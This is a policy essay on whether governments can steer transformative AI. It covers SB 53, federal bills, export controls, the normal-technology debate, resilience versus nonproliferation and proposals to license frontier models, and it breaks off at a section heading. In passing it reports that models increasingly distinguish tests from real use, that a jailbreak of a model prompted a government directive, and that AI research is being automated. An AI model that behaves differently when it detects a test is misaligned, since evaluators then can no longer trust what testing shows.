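# Can legislatures and regulators steer transformative AI?

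## What steering would mean, and the tools a state has

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments have begun to write rules for the systems that might become transformative. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

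People who follow AI regulation disagree about whether it can change how the technology develops. Some of the disagreement is factual, such as how fast a legislature can act. But much of it arises because people use "regulating AI" to mean quite different things, so the terms need defining first.

### Transformative AI and frontier models

The term "transformative AI" comes from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Holden Karnofsky defined it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016). In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that most readers misunderstood how high a bar the definition sets, because they had heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded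 history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise judged AI's effects on business and on state surveillance to be far smaller than those of the industrial revolution.

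A definition based on effects is hard to use in a statute, because nobody can be sure that a system is transformative until society has already changed. Officials need something they can check beforehand, so lawmakers write about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Because the frontier moves, the law also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year.

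### Compute, weights and open-weight models

An AI model of the current kind is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength set by a number called a weight. When someone types a question, the network converts the text to numbers, passes them through the weighted connections and turns the result into an answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that developers show the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months of calculation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

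The industry calls these computing resources "compute". Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train one model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The unit measures an amount of work, not a speed. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

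Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it does not affect most companies. Only a few can afford runs of that size, and they make them once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The measure is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, especially now that models also improve by computing for longer when they answer.

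A trained model's weights are a file. A company can keep the model closed by holding the file on its own servers and selling access through a website or programming interface. The company can then monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, or withdraw the model. If the company instead publishes the file, the model is open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. A government has one company to instruct when a model is closed, but an open-weight model may have thousands of operators in dozens of countries. Even a closed model's capabilities can be partly copied through distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher".

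### Four goals that the debate runs together

A policy steers AI if it changes what is built, when, by whom or under what conditions, compared with what would have happened without the policy. This is a demanding standard, because a law that requires companies to do what they would have done anyway does not meet it.

SB 53 is close to that line. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, which the law now requires. California is not unusual in this. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills on frontier models and found that the modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law while the heaviest failed. SB 53 still steers developers to a small degree, because a large developer can no longer quietly drop its framework and breaks the law if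 it makes a materially false statement about following it.

How much steering a policy needs depends on its goal, and at least four goals travel under the same name.

The most familiar kind of steering is handling harms from use. Suppose that an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim can prove a loss, the developer has assets, and courts have experience ordering one party to compensate another. Policy of this kind can be adequate, meaning that the available tools are enough to reach the goal.

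Setting conditions for release requires more of the state, because officials have to judge what a model might do before it has hurt anyone. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Setting the pace of development is a separate matter, since a company can make progress without releasing anything. An unreleased model can still help design its successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address the pace of development directly.

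The last goal is to shape, over the long run, who ends up with power, how widely the gains spread and whether people stay in charge. Governments often state this goal. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to a summit in India that would help "ensure AI is shaped for humanity, inclusive growth and a sustainable future". Such summits issue declarations, which do not compel developers to do anything. They are aspirational policy, meaning that they name a goal without the means to reach it.

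A measure can achieve a modest goal, such as redress, but not the grand goal of a good future. The liability clause that gets the bank customer's money back would do very little about a slow concentration of power, because no single defendant would have caused it, no claimant could put a figure on the loss, and the change would probably be irreversible by the time of a trial.

### Who acts

A legislature passes statutes, a regulator applies them to particular companies, and an executive (a president, a governor, a cabinet) can issue orders within its existing powers. California's SB 53 shows the usual division of labour. The legislature passed it and the governor signed it. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

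Orders are faster, but they reach only as far as existing law allows. CSIS describes two federal steps from June 2026. An executive order on government access to models before release set up a voluntary framework. On 12 June the government used export controls, where Congress had long ago given it binding powers, to block people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Orders are also easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on the day he returned to office.

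### The tools, from chips to use

A state can intervene at four stages: the making and sale of chips, and a model's training, release, and use.

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain foreign buyers. In AI, those goods are mostly advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add production quotas for chips and identity checks on customers who buy computing power. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models or trains them later, so export controls affect the pace of development and who can compete. The June directive shows that a government can also extend these controls to finished models.

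Public funding acts mostly on training, and it works by making activities possible. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that restrict an activity from policies that create the conditions for one, and notes that public money often shapes a technology long before it is commercially viable. As a small example, SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A state could steer AI without forbidding anything by funding safety research, or models that no company has a reason to build.

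Licensing bans an activity for anyone without permission. A state can require a licence to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, with access to the newest chips as an inducement. A state can also require a licence to release a model, as in the MONITOR Act. The choice matters especially for open-weight models, because people who already have the weights keep them even if the state later withdraws the licence.

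Pre-release testing is meant to show what a model can do before the public gets it. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The SAFE draft would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the work to independent verification organisations. Testing yields information, but somebody still needs the power to act on it. The results are also getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

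Disclosure duties cover AI models from training through use. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. California State Assembly staff called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to achieve safety. The law does not give officials the power to stop a release because a report is alarming.

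Liability applies at the stage of use, after the harm, but it can also lead developers to build more carefully if they expect to pay damages. That influence weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what a company could pay, which is why people who worry about catastrophe seldom rely on lawsuits alone. A duty to keep an off switch also belongs to this stage. CSIS found that the idea had lost traction in the states, but two congressmen took it up again in July 2026. Their AI Kill Switch Act, announced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers can do this on their own servers, but not when an open-weight model is running on someone else's.

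Treaties work through a state's domestic tools, so they have no stage of their own. A government that signs one promises other governments that it will use those tools in a certain way, for example to forbid training runs above some size. The promise is worth little without verification, which lets each side check that the others are keeping it. Most proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* uses as models the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons.

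### Acting too early, too late or too slowly

A state also has to decide when to use its tools. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that there may be no good time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Firms, customers and other technologies have come to depend on the technology as it is, and this entrenchment creates resistance to change. Bengio and colleagues apply this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

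Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that the dilemma can encourage "control pessimism" and then technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever society wants. Collingridge did not draw that conclusion, and spent much of his book on remedies such as keeping several technical options open and limiting entrenchment.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews four decades of experience and finds that rich democracies brought many risks under control, including air pollution and the dangers of civil aviation. They often did so late, for example after millions of polluting cars were already on the road. They tended to succeed when the technology caused harm in familiar ways, or when it was confined to a small number of competently run facilities. The article counts "diffuse,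 expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Most of the measures in the SAFE draft, for example, would take effect 18 months after enactment. People often mention the pacing problem together with Collingridge's, but the two are different. A parliament that could legislate overnight would escape the pacing problem and still face Collingridge's, because it would not know what to enact. The phrase "pacing problem" is the subtitle of a 2011 book that Marchant and Allenby edited with Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Carvão and colleagues credit the idea to that book and to earlier work by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

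Different answers to these difficulties lead to three views. The first is that ordinary law and better institutions are enough, because courts, existing regulators and a society able to absorb shocks can deal with AI much as they dealt with earlier technologies. The second is that states can steer AI, but only if they take new powers over frontier models, including the power to stop a release or deliberately slow development. The third is that policy on transformative AI is aspirational, because competition between companies and between countries sets the course and governments lack the means to change it.

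## The case that ordinary law and stronger institutions are adequate

The best-known defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

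The word "normal" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can also be transformative. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the people and organisations that adopt it, who need time to do so and make choices along the way. They therefore reject technological determinism. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other.

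The essay is meant to describe the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, a large omission in a debate about what states can do.

### Why institutions would have time

The argument begins with a distinction between what AI can do and what people do with it. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then adopt the products, and use spreads as organisations rearrange their work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI affects society mainly through the later steps, which take decades, so a sudden jump in capability would not cause a sudden jump in impact.

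Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. The economist Paul David found that electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station.

Similar constraints slow the adoption of AI, and safety is the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as who will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic shows why hospitals have reason to be cautious. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a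 doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted.

Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of improvement on real roads. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading. Learning about drugs or economic policy, for instance, can require experiments on people, and no society would let a company run as many of those as it liked.

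The evidence on everyday use is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey helped correct the headlines of the time, but it is a poor guide to how much people use AI now, more than two years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor named the rate of adoption in high-stakes work as a measure to watch, and recent evidence on it does not support their view. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption is moving faster than the safeguards. If so, some operators of essential services are being less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Pendleton and colleagues nonetheless propose a resilience agenda, which is the kind of policy Narayanan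 and Kapoor recommend.

Time is of little use unless people stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Organisations can decline to give AI that power. They can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit, and give it access only to what its task requires. These controls don't require a person to approve every action, a requirement that would cancel most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that managers would want the controls anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive errors.

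Narayanan and Kapoor address the worry that competition will punish careful companies. They argue that races to cut corners on safety are common in industrial history and that regulators know how to end them. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all skimped on safety while other people bore the consequences, and they stopped when the law made them bear those consequences themselves. More recently, Waymo, the most cautious of the main self-driving car companies, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

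But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that social media companies neglected safety and that regulators were slow to respond. This was largely because it is harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than to find the cause of a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, and ordinary regulation has a good record only with technologies like cars.

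Proponents of this view conclude that existing regulators should mostly govern AI where people use it, with medical regulators overseeing it in hospitals and aviation regulators in cockpits. New dangers will need new rules, but those can be specific. For example, US regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part.

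This case assumes that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside laboratories matters little. That is plausible for a hospital, which has to protect patients and retrain staff when it adopts AI, but much less plausible for an AI company that uses an unreleased model to do its own research. Such a company has the expertise, motive and freedom to adopt its own product at once, with no sectoral regulator to restrict it.

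### Resilience rather than nonproliferation

If the danger comes from how AI is used, policy should strengthen the places where harm would occur. This approach builds resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. The alternative, nonproliferation, limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models.

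Narayanan and Kapoor took their framework from two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens, whose *Resilience* (2017) distinguishes four ways to govern an emerging technology. Two operate before any harm occurs. Risk analysis estimates a danger and reduces it to an acceptable level, but it works badly when data are limited. Estimates of the risk from dioxins, for example, have differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Precaution restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe, but it usually ignores what people lose by going without it. The other two, liability and resilience, deal with harm after it occurs. Liability works only if a court can establish who caused the harm, and resilience often needs planning well in advance.

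Narayanan and Kapoor judge the first two approaches poorly suited to AI because nobody can reliably identify its risks before deployment. But Marchant and Stevens recommended a mixture of all four, and conceded that the case for precaution is "much stronger" when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Their list of resilience tools also includes product recalls, kill switches and emergency powers, so resilience does not by itself rule out new powers over frontier models.

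Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose is less controversial. They call many measures "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. Governments could protect the free press, fair labour markets and whistleblowers, and hire more technical experts. They could also require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, require companies to report harmful incidents, build early-warning systems, and pay for defences against known threats.

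People with very different forecasts can agree on much of this. Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with others, including people who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. They disagreed about the long run, but their near-term policy priorities largely converged.

The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour include open-weight releases, more competition among developers and several regulators instead of one. These would spread power and give defenders better tools, but they admit that the same measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

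They object to nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep such models scarce. They also think successful nonproliferation would be dangerous. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And if a restricted model leaked, a society that had neglected its other defences would be highly vulnerable.

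They also expect little from safeguards inside the model. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the model usually lacks the context to tell which. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control the dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

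### Why they reject probabilities of catastrophe

One way to choose between these policies is to estimate the odds of disaster. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy, and picks the policy with the highest total. A small chance of an enormous loss can then justify heavy restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the 10% estimate has no basis. Motor insurers can estimate risk from records of similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither comparable events nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of the policies are just as uncertain, since a restriction meant to reduce risk might increase it.

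They also object on political grounds, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this concern drove many of the scholars who opposed California's earlier AI safety bill in 2024. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept, and that do no harm if their assumptions prove false.

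This is a good argument against false precision, but governments still have to judge how likely the bad outcomes are. Narayanan and Kapoor want more open-weight models even though they concede that such models might make a superintelligent AI uncontrollable. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely, or at least far enough off to leave time to change policy.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

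In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson highly praised the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted its economics, noting that U.S. growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He was much less confident about safety, and argued that AI's dangers compel the government to make "extraordinary regulations" that keep some products off the market.

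Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity to prevent harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government by relying on unilateral authority. A measure need not have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be.

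Some proponents of this view consider export controls on chips a modest intervention because countries routinely restrict sales of sensitive goods. They also consider voluntary testing before release modest, and they think it could be useful if it gives defenders time to prepare.

The US government's 12 June directive on foreign access to Mythos and Fable, issued soon afterwards, was a much harder case. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's own employees, so the company had to switch both models off for every customer.

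The directive was clearly precautionary. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed showed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but the government published nothing to check it against.

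The burden also fell on customers who had done nothing wrong. They lost access to the models because somebody might misuse them, and they included cybersecurity defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that security specialists were eager to use Mythos to find and patch flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

The third mark applies less clearly, because the government was using powers that Congress had given it. But Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, points out that nobody in the industry had reason to expect the government to use them this way. There was no public safety standard and no clear route of appeal, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private, so the directive avoided most of what makes a process accountable.

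In a notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. According to Londoño, Fable came back with tighter limits and sent more requests to weaker models. The government had therefore steered an AI model in less than three weeks, faster than any sectoral regulator could have. No one outside the government can say whether the intervention made the public safer.

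Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. A statute granting that power would still be precautionary and would still burden developers, but a legislature would have debated it and courts could review it. To oppose it, Kapoor and Narayanan would have to rely on their other argument, that keeping capabilities scarce does not work for long.

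### Allies who want different things

People who agree that AI is a normal technology can still want opposite policies, because "ordinary law" includes both breaking up monopolies and leaving businesses alone.

*Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali 2025) belongs to the first camp. Asad Ramzanali, who works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He argues that public debate has concentrated on chips and harmful content and neglected the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market. They also design chips, build models and invest in other AI companies, and they have put companies they invested in ahead of start-ups when computing power is short.

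His remedies come from utility regulation. Interoperability rules would require cloud services to work with one another's products, making it easier for customers to leave. Non-discrimination rules would require a provider to treat all customers alike, including its own rivals. If neither was enough, structural separation would stop a company from owning both the cloud and the businesses that depend on it. His precedent is the American railway companies, which had 90% of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. The states, and then Congress, passed laws against discriminatory pricing.

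The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, belongs to the second camp. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) wants lawmakers to check whether existing rules already cover a concern, prevent a patchwork of state laws, teach people about AI, and put safeguards on the government's use of it. She cites the internet as a precedent, arguing that nobody in 1996 could have known how it would develop, and that American companies came to lead the world because the government did not try to decide its course in advance.

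Londoño, also at Cato, argues that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules that could smother a technology before anyone understands its benefits, rather than doing nothing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the November elections, he expected new members to want heavier regulation and the president to be ready to veto it, and hoped the standoff would produce something lighter. The purest version of this position is what the writer Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that under this approach the government would only enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

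Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Cato that the state should not license models, but are otherwise mostly closer to Ramzanali. They worry about concentrated power, suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and want a variety of regulators, which Huddleston sees as a harmful patchwork. Utility rules could change who builds AI and who profits from it, so they are one of the few ordinary tools that address the long-run distribution of power. By contrast, Cato's approach deliberately leaves the direction of the technology mostly to the market.

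### Attackers do not wait for adoption

The claim that institutions have time is strong for jobs but much weaker for crime. A bank may need years to rebuild its procedures around AI, but someone who wants to rob the bank can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan grant this in their reply to Thompson. They explain that their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, and that it never relied on slow adoption.

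They are optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Although anyone could download these tools, including criminals, they became standard equipment for defenders, who know their own systems better and can search them first. AI could become a standard tool for defenders in the same way.

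But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition caused problems, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which are poorly defended now, to be at real risk.

Thompson's objection is strongest here. He argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and it is hard to prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions would gain very little time. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. They add that officials who begin imposing restrictions will keep asking for more power, and point to the US government's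 earlier attempts to restrict encryption software, which it eventually had to abandon.

The reply shows that restrictions cannot replace resilience, but they may still be useful, because a few extra months could matter a great deal to a hospital that has to patch its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan nearly accept this when they say that limits on access might help in the short run.

Biology is a harder case for them. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nothing comparable exists for human bodies. The defences they recommend, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, are sensible, but these are also a form of nonproliferation, since they work by keeping dangerous materials, instead of models, from most people. A pandemic is also the kind of serious and irreversible harm for which Marchant and Stevens thought precaution had a stronger case.

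Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. They could find no concrete federal action even on measures that they and their opponents both support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They still think the effort is worth making, because better policymaking would help with every later technology, and because a government that neglects resilience will end up forced into harsher and less effective measures. Those are reasons to build the institutions, but until somebody does, the resilience agenda in the United States will remain more an aspiration than an adequate response.

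### Whether the comparison with earlier technologies holds

Other critics deny that AI is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035 but argues that this would not make AI normal, because slow adoption reveals something about institutions and very little about the technology. Oliviahelens also argues that earlier inventions gave human minds better tools, whereas AI may come to do the mind's work.

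The critique also disputes the claim that no AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. Every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in "people plus AI", so the claim can hardly be false. In chess, teams of a human and a computer could outplay the strongest computers for years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but by around 2013, according to oliviahelens, the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this example and attributed it to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. However, speed is a poor explanation for AI's results in mathematics, where it has found proofs that people had sought for years.

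In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can test their view: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critique disputes the first prediction by citing the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. It disputes the second with an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in one-on-one debates. The forecasting result is stronger evidence against their view, because people in the debates risked nothing by changing their minds, and Narayanan and Kapoor had specifically excluded persuasion of that kind.

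Narayanan and Kapoor generally answer such criticism by saying that their thesis is modest. In their 2025 guide they called it "a very weak claim", one that many people hold without realising it. That protects it from most counterexamples but weakens its link to policy. Almost everyone can agree that AI affects society gradually and through organisations, but it does not follow that licensing frontier models is a mistake. To show that, they need more disputable claims about how fast AI is adopted, whether defenders keep their advantage, and how little restrictions can achieve. Even so, oliviahelens thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because a society facing a truly abnormal technology would be foolish to slow down its own defences.

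### The restatement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, to announce a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the announcement, restates the position for a world where AI has advanced a great deal.

Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and ignore the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe, do the same. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want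 the technology to fit round them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and say that few others do.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials take years, whatever AI discovers, even though enthusiasts expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly every disease quickly. But they also ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

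Some of this is only a change of emphasis. They call advanced AI "transformative", but the 2025 essay had already used that word for electricity and the internet. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, that resilience is the most neglected defence, and that policy should plan for capable models to be widely available.

Two changes are more fundamental. In 2025 they described existing institutions mainly as a source of layered protection, though they already wanted those institutions to be more expert and less bound by procedure. They now say that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The case for adequacy therefore depends on larger reforms, which have not happened yet.

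The other change concerns recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay accepted that it might be possible but expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, and treated the speed of laboratory progress as largely irrelevant. Meanwhile, people in the industry have come to expect it much sooner. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 60%. Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure progress towards it directly, as an early warning. They see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Such results date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

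An early warning is useful only if the government can respond to it. The 2025 essay advised policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changed. A state that had to restrain a company's internal research at short notice would need legal powers that no hospital or aviation regulator has.

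## The case for new powers over the most advanced models

People who hold the second view think the main gap in ordinary law is that it has little power over a company's internal research. They see AI as a fundamental transition because it may take over the work of invention, including the invention of better AI. They think states can steer it, but only by regulating how companies develop models as well as how people use them.

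Supporters of these powers want them in addition to ordinary law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes any weakening of liability, and Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that includes both stricter rules on developers and investment in resilience.

### Why a company's own research matters

The case rests heavily on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for AI that builds its successor with full autonomy, which no system can do yet. But companies have partly automated the process by having each model write code and run experiments for the next. The next model then arrives sooner and is better at research, which shortens the wait for the one after that. METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November 2026 that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to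 The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

All this can happen before there is a product for customers to complain about or victims to sue over, so a rule that applies at release may come several generations of models too late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that self-improvement will also push developers and countries to compete harder, and create problems that "existing institutions are not equipped to address".

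Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see good evidence that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI progress. The argument still does not depend on the most dramatic forecasts. If a safety team needs a fixed number of months to understand each new model, even a doubling of speed could leave it behind.

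### Testing before release

The mildest of the main proposals, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), would base AI rules on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would go to an outside tester, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

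If the model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to guard their weights against theft and promptly report serious incidents. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

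Amodei had previously asked for less because, he writes, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. He cites the Collingridge dilemma as part of the reason Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53 instead. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model then convinced him that the risks had arrived. He thinks the strongest systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes and need stricter rules, but in June he considered it too early to write them.

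Under this proposal, the tester would check whether a model could automate research, but a company ordered not to release the model could in principle comply and still use it to build the next one.

### Slowing development itself

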